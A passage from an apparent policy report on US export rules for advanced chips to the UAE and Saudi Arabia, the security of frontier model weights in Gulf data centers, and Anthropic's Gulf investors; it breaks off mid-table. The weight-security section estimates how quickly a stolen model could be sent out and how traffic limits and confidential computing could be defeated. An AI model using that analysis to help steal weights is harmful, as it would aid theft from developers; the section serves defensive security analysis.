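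The control on weights lapsed too, but the Commerce Department found another way to restrict models. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. S&P Global (2026) reported that the department partly reversed the order after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. Kessler said that such letters do not need the review by other departments that license applications get.

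This episode matters to a government that has built its services on American AI, although it was not specific to the Gulf. A letter to the model's developer could cut off the service even if the chips are in the UAE and every license is in order.

### The 2025 chip deal

According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*, Reuters reported in May 2025 that the US and the UAE had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. If all were Blackwell chips, a full year's imports would need 0.95 to 1.25 gigawatts, so filling the 5-gigawatt campus would take four or five years. Each year's chips for G42 would need about 200 megawatts. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country 20,000 Blackwell chips over three years, not counting the allowances for vetted companies.

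The licenses came more slowly than the announcement suggested. Press reports in October 2025 said that Lutnick had held back chips until the UAE settled its promised investments in the United States, and that BIS issued the first licenses under the deal once Emirati plans were firmer. If so, the investments and the chips were linked in practice as well as in the framework. The reports relied on unnamed officials, so the exact condition is uncertain.

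In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. G42's allowance was about a third of the yearly share Reuters had reported. It would fill well under half of Stargate UAE's first stage, though American companies could bring in their own chips under separate licenses.

In 2026 the press reported that Washington was considering a broader version of this bargain, which would make foreign investment in US data centers a condition of large chip exports. This had not become a rule by late July. Kessler's statement that the Diffusion Rule would have no successor makes a worldwide investment condition less likely, but Morgan Lewis says the administration was turning to other new rules, which could include a narrower condition. For now, the link between chips and investment depends on separate deals with each country. Washington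 can press a Gulf fund to invest by delaying a license, and it does not have to publish how much investment it wants.

### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS then moved the UAE from the suspect country groups D:3 and D:4 to the trusted group A:5. A Wall Street Journal story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, compared the new treatment to that of European countries, South Korea and India. The UAE's old group had included China and Yemen.

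On its own, this change would have let every buyer in the country get advanced chips without a license, because BIS does not enforce the license requirement for A:5 members. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE alone, with an exemption that applies only if the recipient and every end user of the hardware are on a list.

The listed American companies and the government agencies also get Strategic Trade Authorization, an exemption for a wider range of sensitive goods. The companies can use it to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centers.

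| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications involving it | No | Not applicable |
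| Other companies | No, but they can apply to join the list | No, but they can apply | Not applicable |

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, so if the quota that Reuters reported still exists, it is in an agreement between the governments.

The government exemption does not cover state-owned companies, so ADNOC and Mubadala cannot import chips without a license. They can presumably still rent computing from G42 or Microsoft, since the exemption concerns who receives the hardware. Anthropic is not on the list either. It can reach Emirati customers through Microsoft's data centers, but it would need BIS's approval to put its own advanced chips in Abu Dhabi.

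BIS must decide within 30 days on a company's request to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce makes the decision after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary license applications, have no stated role in the decision.

According to Morgan Lewis, BIS's promise appears only in the introduction to the rule, so MGX still needs approval for each transaction. MGX's position is therefore weaker than some headlines implied, but the promise is still valuable because a license application can take months.

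BIS published the rule as final, without a public comment period. It estimated that the change would spare exporters about 50 license applications a year and save them $950 in paperwork. Analysts told the Journal that the greater chip access could be worth billions of dollars.

#### Reasons for the upgrade

BIS cited the UAE's help during the war with Iran, its status as a US Major Defense Partner since 2024 and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. It also said it keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for smuggling.

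The Journal treated the war as the most important factor. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. After the war began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House and cited India, which had become a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and later received better trade treatment. People familiar with the talks said the White House was more receptive to the Emiratis than before.

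Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". This is a fair criticism of the reasons BIS gave, most of which concern the alliance. The Diffusion Rule set detailed security conditions, including guard patrols and annual outside audits, and the July rule contains no comparable list for G42. But G42 already had some security measures in place. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies had built security and anti-smuggling programs to satisfy earlier US approvals. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary inaccurate.

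### The deadline for G42

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. In the introduction to the rule, BIS says the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027". The regulation itself has only a note that the exemption ends automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 would therefore seem to need some action from BIS to keep the exemption even if it had become a U.S. company. Egan, Leiter and colleagues give the date as April 10 in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, but the published rule has April 6 in both places.

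BIS did not define "US company". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) discusses three possible meanings: registration in an American state, sale of a majority stake to an American buyer, and a separate American-controlled board for the sensitive parts of the business. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition. The choice matters greatly to the UAE because registration is paperwork, whereas a sale would give up control.

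G42's intentions are unclear. In July the Journal reported that Emirati officials had told Washington G42 planned to become an American company with mostly American owners, and in September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a sale. By November G42 would say only that it already had substantial US ties and would comply with all requirements. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep the status than to restructure the company for it.

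G42 has a commercial reason to resist US ownership. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they keep legal and political control over their data. American law lets investigators with a warrant demand data from US companies wherever it is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership "would fatally compromise" this pitch. His point is strongest for foreign governments that buy from G42 specifically to avoid US jurisdiction. It is weaker for customers who already run OpenAI's models on American chips, because they have accepted a good deal of dependence on the United States.

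The deadline may also be a way to keep bargaining. Washington could tie a renewal to the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, or ask for a share of G42, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel. The UAE also has leverage, because Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, which have influence in Washington, own parts of G42, and Emirati funds are large investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A simple renewal seems most likely, because it requires little of either side and lets Washington set another deadline.

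If the exemption lapsed, the effect on Stargate UAE would depend on who owns its chips, which the partners have not disclosed. OpenAI's and Oracle's exemptions have no end date, so they could keep importing hardware for themselves. If G42 buys the chips and rents them out, new shipments would need licenses again from April. G42 would presumably keep its existing chips, but it could not count on replacing them with newer models.

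### Why Saudi Arabia's access is narrower

In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 got approvals of the same size. The July rule does not mention Saudi Arabia. Humain still depends on licenses for particular products and users. BIS can revoke these licenses, and Park told EnterpriseAM that such access "may be ephemeral".

Humain hoped for 400,000 chips over four years but has approval for only 35,000, counted in GB300 equivalents. Its October 2026 order was for about 6,000 Blackwell and 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. If each of the more powerful Vera Rubin chips counted as two GB300s, the order would come to about 48,000, and Humain would need further permission.

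American companies face the same limit in Saudi Arabia, because BIS exempted Amazon, xAI and the others only for their UAE sites. The 150,000 chips planned for Amazon and Humain's AI Zone in Riyadh would need licenses even if Amazon owned all of them. A US company choosing between Abu Dhabi and Riyadh now has a regulatory reason to prefer Abu Dhabi, regardless of how much either state has invested in the company.

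Park sees two main explanations. The first is that the UAE has a closer formal defense partnership with Washington than Saudi Arabia, which, like Qatar, has the more common status of Major Non-NATO Ally. The second is that the UAE has a US export officer in the country, which makes it easier for Washington to see Emirati compliance. It is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement.

Timing may partly explain why the UAE has an export rule and Saudi Arabia does not. The UAE signed its AI framework in May 2025, and Saudi Arabia signed its own memorandum six months later. The Emirati framework took 14 months to produce a rule, so a Saudi equivalent could still follow, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for other Gulf partners. Ties to China do not clearly explain the difference, because both countries have them. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia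 since 2023, and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

### The World Liberty Financial controversy

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the central figure in the UAE's campaign for chips, also became a business partner of the Trump family. He is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, and he controls G42 and leads MGX. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company that Tahnoon backs, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. The Wall Street Journal reported that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities. At least $31 million went to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy.

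MGX also did business with World Liberty in 2025, when it used the firm's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, here one dollar. Until then, the issuer holds the buyer's dollars and earns interest on them. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

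Democrats argue that these payments may have influenced chip policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the sentence about MGX in the July rule and called for Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told Kessler that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee published a report in June 2026 alleging that US decisions benefiting the UAE repeatedly followed Emirati investments.

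Everyone accused denies a connection between the World Liberty deal and chip policy. Kessler said he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives. World Liberty's spokesman said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the deal and that any claim linking it to chip policy was "100% false", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence*. The White House points out that Trump's children manage the trust that holds his assets. In a November 2026 interview, Trump said he knew nothing about World Liberty's arrangements and didn't know whether its foreign investors thought they were buying influence.

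No published evidence, including the Senate staff report, shows that anyone traded chips for the investment. The order of events fits the critics' account, but it also fits others. The UAE had been pressing for chips since the Biden administration, which licensed Microsoft's first shipments there. An Emirati stake does not explain why Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same approval as the UAE's G42 in November 2025. The UAE got more favorable treatment than Saudi Arabia only after fighting alongside the United States. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain, because BIS named no other investment fund and gave no reason for favoring this one.

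More evidence may come out in 2027 because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and gain subpoena power in January. Senator Richard Blumenthal has given World Liberty until January 4 to hand over records, according to IBTimes UK's *'Every President Has Had This Problem'*. In October, a shareholder of Circle, a rival stablecoin company, filed a lawsuit alleging that the Aryam and MGX transactions violated the Foreign Emoluments Clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions*. This part of the US Constitution bars officials from accepting certain payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Lawyers dispute whether it covers a private investment of this kind, and no court has ruled that it does.

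## Does a Gulf data center mean frontier model weights are stored there?

US rules now determine who may bring advanced chips into the UAE, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no general control on model weights, because it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which would have created one, before enforcing it. Whether a frontier model's weights reach the Gulf therefore depends mostly on how its developer uses the chips there.

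A Gulf data center can serve an AI company without storing the weights of its best model. If someone in Riyadh asks ChatGPT a question and a machine in Germany answers, the question and the reply cross borders but the weights stay in Germany. If a machine in Abu Dhabi computes the answer, it needs the weights in its memory, so the developer must first send a full copy to Abu Dhabi. If the developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi, the weights are created there.

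A developer could in principle split a model between two countries and keep part of it at home, but replies would be slow. The model generates one token at a time, and each token would require a round trip between the two sites. Abu Dhabi is about 4,800 kilometers from Frankfurt, so a signal through optical fiber needs at least 48 milliseconds to go there and back. That would add at least 24 seconds to a 500-token reply.

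Keeping customers' data in the country is a stronger reason than speed to run the whole model in the Gulf. A ministry or oil company that wants to process its documents inside the country needs the model there too, so the Gulf states' demand for control over their own data brings foreign weights into the region. Running the model locally saves little time, since one round trip to Frankfurt adds only a twentieth of a second to a reply.

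Where the weights are stored matters only for closed models, not for the open ones that OpenAI included in its offer to governments in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025).

### How little space a model needs

AI companies rarely publish the size of their closed models. If a frontier model had one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, then storing them at one byte each would take 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

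Each Nvidia GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so four chips can hold the model. A rack of 72 chips has about 20 terabytes. It needs much of that for the conversations it is handling but still has plenty of room for at least one complete copy. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would power roughly 1,100 to 1,400 racks, so the site could hold more than a thousand copies.

The result does not depend much on the assumed size. The last column of the table is based on a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices have.

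| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | GB300 chips needed to hold them | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 2 | 1.1 hours |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 4 | 2.2 hours |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 7 | 4.4 hours |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5 TB | 18 | 11 hours |

A thief needs only one of the thousand copies, and could run it on a few chips.

One defense is to limit how fast data can leave the machines, as the Diffusion Rule would have required. This can work because text answers are small. An English answer of 2,500 characters is about 2.5 kilobytes, so the 1 TB model is as large as 400 million answers. If a site with 1,400 racks sent that many answers in a day, each rack would send about 0.7 gigabytes. A thief who controlled one rack and kept to its normal traffic would need almost four years to send out the model, but one who controlled the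 whole site's traffic could do it in a day by doubling the flow. The limit is also harder to set for a site that sends out images and video, because those files are much larger than text.

### What the protections leave open

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the right key can read them. It protects them well on a disk or on the way to Abu Dhabi, and the developer can keep the key in the United States and release it only when a machine starts up. But chips cannot run a model on encrypted weights at any practical speed, so the weights have to be readable somewhere inside the machine while it works.

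*Confidential computing* is meant to keep data encrypted, or sealed off inside the processor, while the model runs, so that even an administrator of the machine can't read the weights. The chip also produces a signed report of the software it is running, and the developer can withhold the decryption key if the report shows the wrong software. The developer still has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have also broken several versions of this technology by attaching equipment to the machine, which requires the physical access that a data center's owner has.

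Staff controls can address some of the risks that technical safeguards miss. A developer can screen people, limit who may enter a room and require two people for sensitive work. But it still needs local technicians, who replace failed parts every day at a site with 100,000 chips. They are subject to the host country's laws, and its government can pressure them or their families.

Site inspections are better at detecting missing chips than stolen weights, because an inspector can count processors but copying a model leaves every machine in place. Washington has asked for compliance checks before allowing chip exports. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes a voluntary Biden-era program that authorized exports to operators the government had approved in advance. Such checks can reveal weak security, but they are unlikely to detect someone copying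 weights out of the facility.

Together, these measures protect weights best against a sudden seizure. If soldiers took over a data center and cut the power, the weights would vanish from the chips' memory and the encrypted copies on disk would be useless without the key, though the soldiers would still have the chips. The owner also loses machines to war damage, such as the damage to Amazon's sites that Zanon mentions, but the developer can send the weights again from elsewhere.

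A patient insider with the host government's help is harder to guard against. Spies and dishonest employees also threaten a developer's weights in the United States, so a Gulf site adds to an existing risk. How much it adds depends on who runs the site and what they could gain.

### Four kinds of control

Announcements often describe a project as "sovereign" without specifying what the host country controls. Control of a model can mean ownership, physical custody, remote access or legal jurisdiction, and different parties may hold each of these. The last column applies these four distinctions to the OpenAI models that now run in the UAE.

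| Kind of control | What it means | OpenAI's models in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The right to decide who may copy or use the weights | OpenAI |
| Physical custody | Possession of the machines that hold the weights | The data center's operator, apparently G42 for the oil company ADNOC |
| Remote access | The ability to use the model, or manage the machines, over a network | Customers can use the model, and OpenAI decides who gets deeper access |
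| Legal jurisdiction | The power to give orders that a court will enforce | The UAE over the building and the people in it, the United States over OpenAI and the chips |

Entrepreneur Middle East reported that ADNOC's new system combines OpenAI's models with "G42's UAE-based sovereign AI infrastructure". If that is accurate, an Emirati company has custody of machines that hold an American company's weights. ADNOC itself gets only remote access, so it can send the model a question about an oil field but cannot copy the weights, retrain them or keep using them if OpenAI ends the service. In a statement mohamedbinzayed.ae published at the launch of Stargate UAE, Ellison promised that Emirati agencies would connect their data to the most advanced models, which they could also do without being given the weights.

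Customers want their own country's law to cover their data, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) used this as a selling point, offering local computing in Britain for uses "where jurisdiction matters". The developer, however, wants its model weights to fall under the law of its own country. One data center can't fully satisfy both, because police who can enter it to protect a ministry's files can also reach the machine that holds the model.

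If G42, which has custody of the machines, became a US company, Washington would gain more legal power over it. The machines and most of the staff would still be in Abu Dhabi.

### OpenAI's security commitments

In a short paper, *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, OpenAI sets out its security policy for foreign sites and makes three main commitments.

OpenAI promises layered technical protections that become stronger as its models become more capable, including cryptography and "hardware-backed security", which probably means something like confidential computing. The threats it lists include physical breaches, dishonest insiders, supply-chain tampering and advanced hacking.

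OpenAI also promises to oversee everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and says no person or organization will get that access without its direct approval. Read literally, this bars the host government and G42 from the weights unless OpenAI agrees. It is less clear whether the promise covers an electrician or guard who has physical access to the racks but no account on the system.

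Before each deployment of a new model, OpenAI will assess the risks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks. It concedes that some advanced models may present risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments". A country that hosts an OpenAI data center may therefore get OpenAI's best model late or not at all.

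Gulf governments present the deals as a partnership at the frontier of AI, but OpenAI reserves the right to keep its strongest models elsewhere. OpenAI's principles for the program include maintaining "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America". The paper ties partner countries' investment in the American Stargate to a separate commitment to strong security standards and strong networks of partners. OpenAI thus presents the investment clause, which also raises money, as part of its security policy.

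The main weakness is that OpenAI judges its own decisions. The paper sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous for a given site and provides for no outside review. OpenAI has reasons to approve deployments in Abu Dhabi, where the state is an investor through MGX and a customer through ADNOC. It also has reasons to be careful, because stolen weights could cost it far more than a Gulf contract is worth and could lead Washington to block its foreign projects.

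According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the two governments' May 2025 framework also sets a benchmark for "securing AI models, semiconductors and data". The embassy's description is promotional, and the published chip rule of July 2026 lists no conditions for protecting weights.

### G42's controlled environment

G42 has its own security system, the Regulated Technology Environment, for the American chips it operates. G42 says it developed the system in close coordination with the US and Emirati governments. The system includes physical barriers, login controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and separation of the regulated machines from others. G42 says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security measures for federal agencies.

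Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that when Washington approved chip sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it made them conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 said at the time that its use of the chips would be governed by the Regulated Technology Environment, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. G42 therefore has a commercial reason to maintain these controls, because they help it keep its supply of chips.

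G42 later announced plans to go further by verifying where each regulated chip is and who physically controls it, and by using cryptography to track how much computing each cluster does, down to the token. Regulators would be able to see this information continuously. G42 linked the plan to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the AI supply chain, and hopes other member countries will copy it. In The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, says the approach could be "unprecedented".

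G42 did not explain how it would check a chip's location. One known method is to time the chip's replies to a trusted computer. A chip that answers a computer in Abu Dhabi within a millisecond must be within about 100 kilometers of it, because a signal in fiber cannot make a longer round trip in that time. A chip smuggled to Beijing, about 6,000 kilometers away, would take at least 60 milliseconds to answer.

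Location checks cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a machine in Abu Dhabi, and the machine would still pass every location check. Planned usage tracking is meant to help, but a token count shows how much work a customer did without revealing its purpose or the customer's real identity. Finding those out requires the know-your-customer checks that the U.S. Department of Commerce described in 2025.

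Both the existing environment and the planned additions are designed mainly around chips, the items the export rules cover. Screening staff and separating machines also help protect any weights stored on those machines, but tracking the chips does little for the weights, since a stolen copy can run on other hardware. Most of what is known about the system comes from G42, which calls it a "gold standard".

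### Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign data centers

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would allow data centers inside the kingdom to operate under a foreign country's law. The idea comes from the *data embassy*, a data center that one country hosts and another controls legally. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first data embassy agreement in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, said in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for data embassies.

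DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* describes three arrangements:

- A private hub, which a foreign government would operate by itself.
- An extended hub, which an authorized company would operate under the foreign country's law, for its own use or for customers.
- A virtual hub, which a Saudi service provider would manage while a designated foreign state had jurisdiction.

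An American AI company that wanted US law to cover its weights in Riyadh would probably need an extended hub. Private and extended hubs would both require an agreement between the two governments, so Washington would have to sign one first. A virtual hub would offer the company less, because a Saudi provider would have custody of the machines.

Under a virtual hub, Saudi authorities would help enforce binding orders from the foreign state, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*. But they would keep the right to intervene at any time if they thought an activity threatened the kingdom's national interests. That exception makes the promise weakest in a serious dispute, when a company would most need it. Ashurst, another law firm, also questions the scheme's practicality in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*.

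In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that some analysts and industry insiders expected the law to help Saudi Arabia get American chips, reasoning that Washington would be more willing to send them to buildings outside Saudi jurisdiction. But the US government approved chips for Humain in November 2025 without the law. US licensing depends on where the chips go and who receives them, so putting the building under another country's courts would not remove the license requirement.

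The draft law was still under review in June 2026, more than a year after the public consultation, according to *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a post on the news blog Across Africa News. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) also left it off its July list of the main new Saudi AI policies. A company planning a Saudi site in late 2026 should not count on the law to protect its models.

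### Which models run in the Gulf

OpenAI's guarantees to business customers are the clearest evidence that closed American models are in the region. One guarantee, *data residency*, covers where OpenAI stores a customer's conversations and files, and the other, *inference residency*, covers where the chips that process them are.

The UAE got data residency first, in November 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that it applied only to stored data, so a model abroad could still process files that an Emirati company kept in the UAE. Storing data this way does not put model weights in the country. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* listed ten places with the same option, including Britain, Japan and India.

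By about August 2026, OpenAI had added inference residency in the UAE for ChatGPT's business and education customers. This was a first in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. Only the United States and a European region also have it. Inference residency guarantees that processors in the UAE run the model on the customer's content, which requires the weights. OpenAI has therefore almost certainly put copies of closed models in the country, although it advertises the service as a protection for customers' data.

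OpenAI has changed which models it supports for inference residency. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Enables Inference Residency for UAE Enterprise and Education Users* reported support for GPT-5.2 at launch. One undated version of OpenAI's help page lists only GPT-5.2, for ChatGPT and the API. Another lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and a third, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, covers the whole GPT-5.6 family.

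The order of the versions is uncertain, but OpenAI most likely began with an older model and then added newer ones. Image generation fits this order, because the versions with fewer models list it as missing from the UAE service and the version with the full GPT-5.6 family does not. None of the three versions includes GPT-6, the next generation, though all of them may predate it. The OpenAI models in the UAE therefore appear to be close to the frontier but may not include the company's newest. Any delay could come from OpenAI's security review, a shortage of chips or the ordinary work of setting up a new region.

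The Abu Dhabi government's food-import pilot uses this service, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). In its statement in The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*, ADNOC does not specify which GPT models will run in the country.

MENA Startup Digest reports that functions such as checking users' logins, routing requests and analyzing usage may still run outside the country. This limits the customer's independence and gives OpenAI a useful form of remote control, because a ministry could lose access to a model hosted in its own country if OpenAI's login system failed or OpenAI shut off its account.

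Some of Anthropic's weights are probably in the UAE too, because Microsoft offers Anthropic's models from its data centers there.

### Whether anyone has trained a frontier model there

The evidence on training is mostly plans, such as HUMAIN's for training future Grok models and Luma's for training its own models in Saudi Arabia. In AAP's release, G42 described the Abu Dhabi campus as a source of computing capacity and fast inference for the region. No completed training run for a frontier model appears in these announcements.

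The first stage of Stargate UAE would be large enough for a serious training run. Its 80,000 to 100,000 Blackwell chips, working at a third of their theoretical speed, would take about 14 to 17 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. A run ten times as large would take about five months. These estimates assume that a single fast network connects the chips, which must constantly exchange results during training. They also assume that one developer uses all the chips, and a run would take longer if several customers shared them.

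Training would also put more at risk than inference does. The site would hold the training software, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages, as well as the finished weights. Some of those copies would not yet have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic has objected to training clusters in the Gulf on security grounds, and OpenAI's principle of keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America suggests that it would do its largest training runs there.

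## Does taking Gulf money lead an AI lab to build in the Gulf?

Anthropic opposes large training clusters in the Gulf, yet Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's QIA both own shares in it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 that the company could take Gulf money without putting its computing there. If he was right, even a frontier lab can accept Gulf investment without building there in return.

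### Amodei's argument

Amodei explained his reasoning to employees in a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, on July 20, 2025, the date given by Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. The magazine WIRED obtained the message, and Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, quotes much of it. The argument has six steps:

1. The Gulf has "a truly giant amount of capital", which Amodei put at $100 billion or more, and a lab without access to it will find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
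2. Anthropic can accept investments that are "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", because they give the investor no leverage over the company.
3. Anthropic should not agree to large training clusters in the region, since these would hand part of the AI supply chain to authoritarian governments.
4. Even without a contract, an investor may gain "some soft power", because the company will hope for its money in later rounds.
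5. The company may be unable to get the largest sums without giving investors some of what they want.
6. Anthropic should therefore raise what it can without such concessions and refuse the rest.

If Anthropic could not keep up without Gulf capital, it would struggle to refuse a fund that asked for a data center. Its plan to take the money but refuse such conditions works only if Gulf funds will invest large sums without them, or if Anthropic can get enough money elsewhere.

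### The race to the bottom

Amodei blamed the change in policy on competition, describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". OpenAI already had MGX as a partner in the American Stargate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also accompanied President Trump to the Gulf in May 2025, but Anthropic was absent. Amodei wrote that without a common position among the labs, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company".

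Labs offered Gulf money face a collective-action problem, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose a Gulf fund offers $10 billion to each of two equally matched labs, on condition that the lab builds a training cluster in the fund's country. A lab that accepts gains $10 billion, and the other loses $8 billion because its better-funded rival wins customers. Every cluster also costs each lab $4 billion in security risk, since stolen weights would harm the whole industry. The table gives one lab's result in billions of dollars.

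| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab refuses | 0 | −12 |
| Lab accepts | +6 | −6 |

The lab does better by accepting whatever the rival does. If the rival refuses, the lab gains $6 billion instead of nothing, and if the rival accepts, it loses $6 billion instead of $12 billion. The rival reasons the same way, so both accept and each loses $6 billion, although neither would have lost anything if both had refused. More generally, if the money is worth *g* to a lab, a rival's money costs it *r* and each cluster costs each lab *c*, a lab will accept whenever *g* is greater than *c*. When both accept, they end up worse off than if both had refused whenever *g* is less than *r* + 2*c*.

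Amodei's compromise changes the choice. If the fund will also invest $7 billion with no conditions, agreeing to the cluster brings only $3 billion more, which is less than the $4 billion of added risk, so both labs take the unconditional money and refuse the cluster. If the unconditional offer is only $5 billion, the cluster is worth accepting again. A fund therefore has a reason to keep its unconditional offer small if it mainly wants data centers, but not if it mainly wants returns.

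A government rule that binds every lab can also end the race. The Diffusion Rule's limits on training abroad would have come close to doing this, but the Commerce Department abandoned them in May 2025, two months before Amodei wrote his memo. His complaint about the lack of a common position was therefore fair, though any lab can use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything its rivals already do.

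### Objections and replies

Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Amodei had written in a 2024 essay that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* presented the memo as another case of an AI company dropping its ethics to pay for infrastructure. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) repeated the accusation the following June, just after Anthropic published a policy paper urging the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Biddle objected that the policy paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company.

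The memo distinguishes selling shares from handing over infrastructure, and says Anthropic would have preferred a position that all the labs shared. This is a reasonable defense of the investment, because a shareholder with less than 5 percent does not set the terms on which AI arrives. It does not answer Biddle's point about the paper's omission of the UAE. An investor's soft power could easily lead a company to avoid awkward subjects, which requires no contract and little sacrifice from the company. But the passages Biddle quotes concern China, and a paper about competition with China might have left out the UAE anyway.

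Amodei told employees that the investment would benefit "dictators" and called this "a real downside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he argued that a company cannot easily operate on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

An MGX spokesperson put the firm's unrealized gain on its Anthropic shares at about $20 billion after the first day of trading in November 2026, Varghese reports. Part of this may belong to outside investors in MGX's funds. A purely financial stake limits what an investor can demand from Anthropic but not how it uses the profits, so Abu Dhabi can spend its part on anything, including the kind of training cluster that Amodei opposed.

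Amodei himself raised the objection that pressure would build with each funding round, and his only safeguard against it was to keep refusing. The company's record shows how well that has worked so far.

### Anthropic's Gulf investors since 2024

In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi investment, citing national security. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had at first ruled out money from the whole region. But the same year, a UAE investment firm bought Anthropic shares from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had owned about 8 percent of the company. (Kurko mistakenly describes this as Anthropic's stake in FTX.) The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, so the sale gave Anthropic a Gulf shareholder but no new capital.

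The first Gulf investment in one of Anthropic's own funding rounds came six weeks after the memo.

| Date | Amount raised | Company's valuation | Gulf investor named | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
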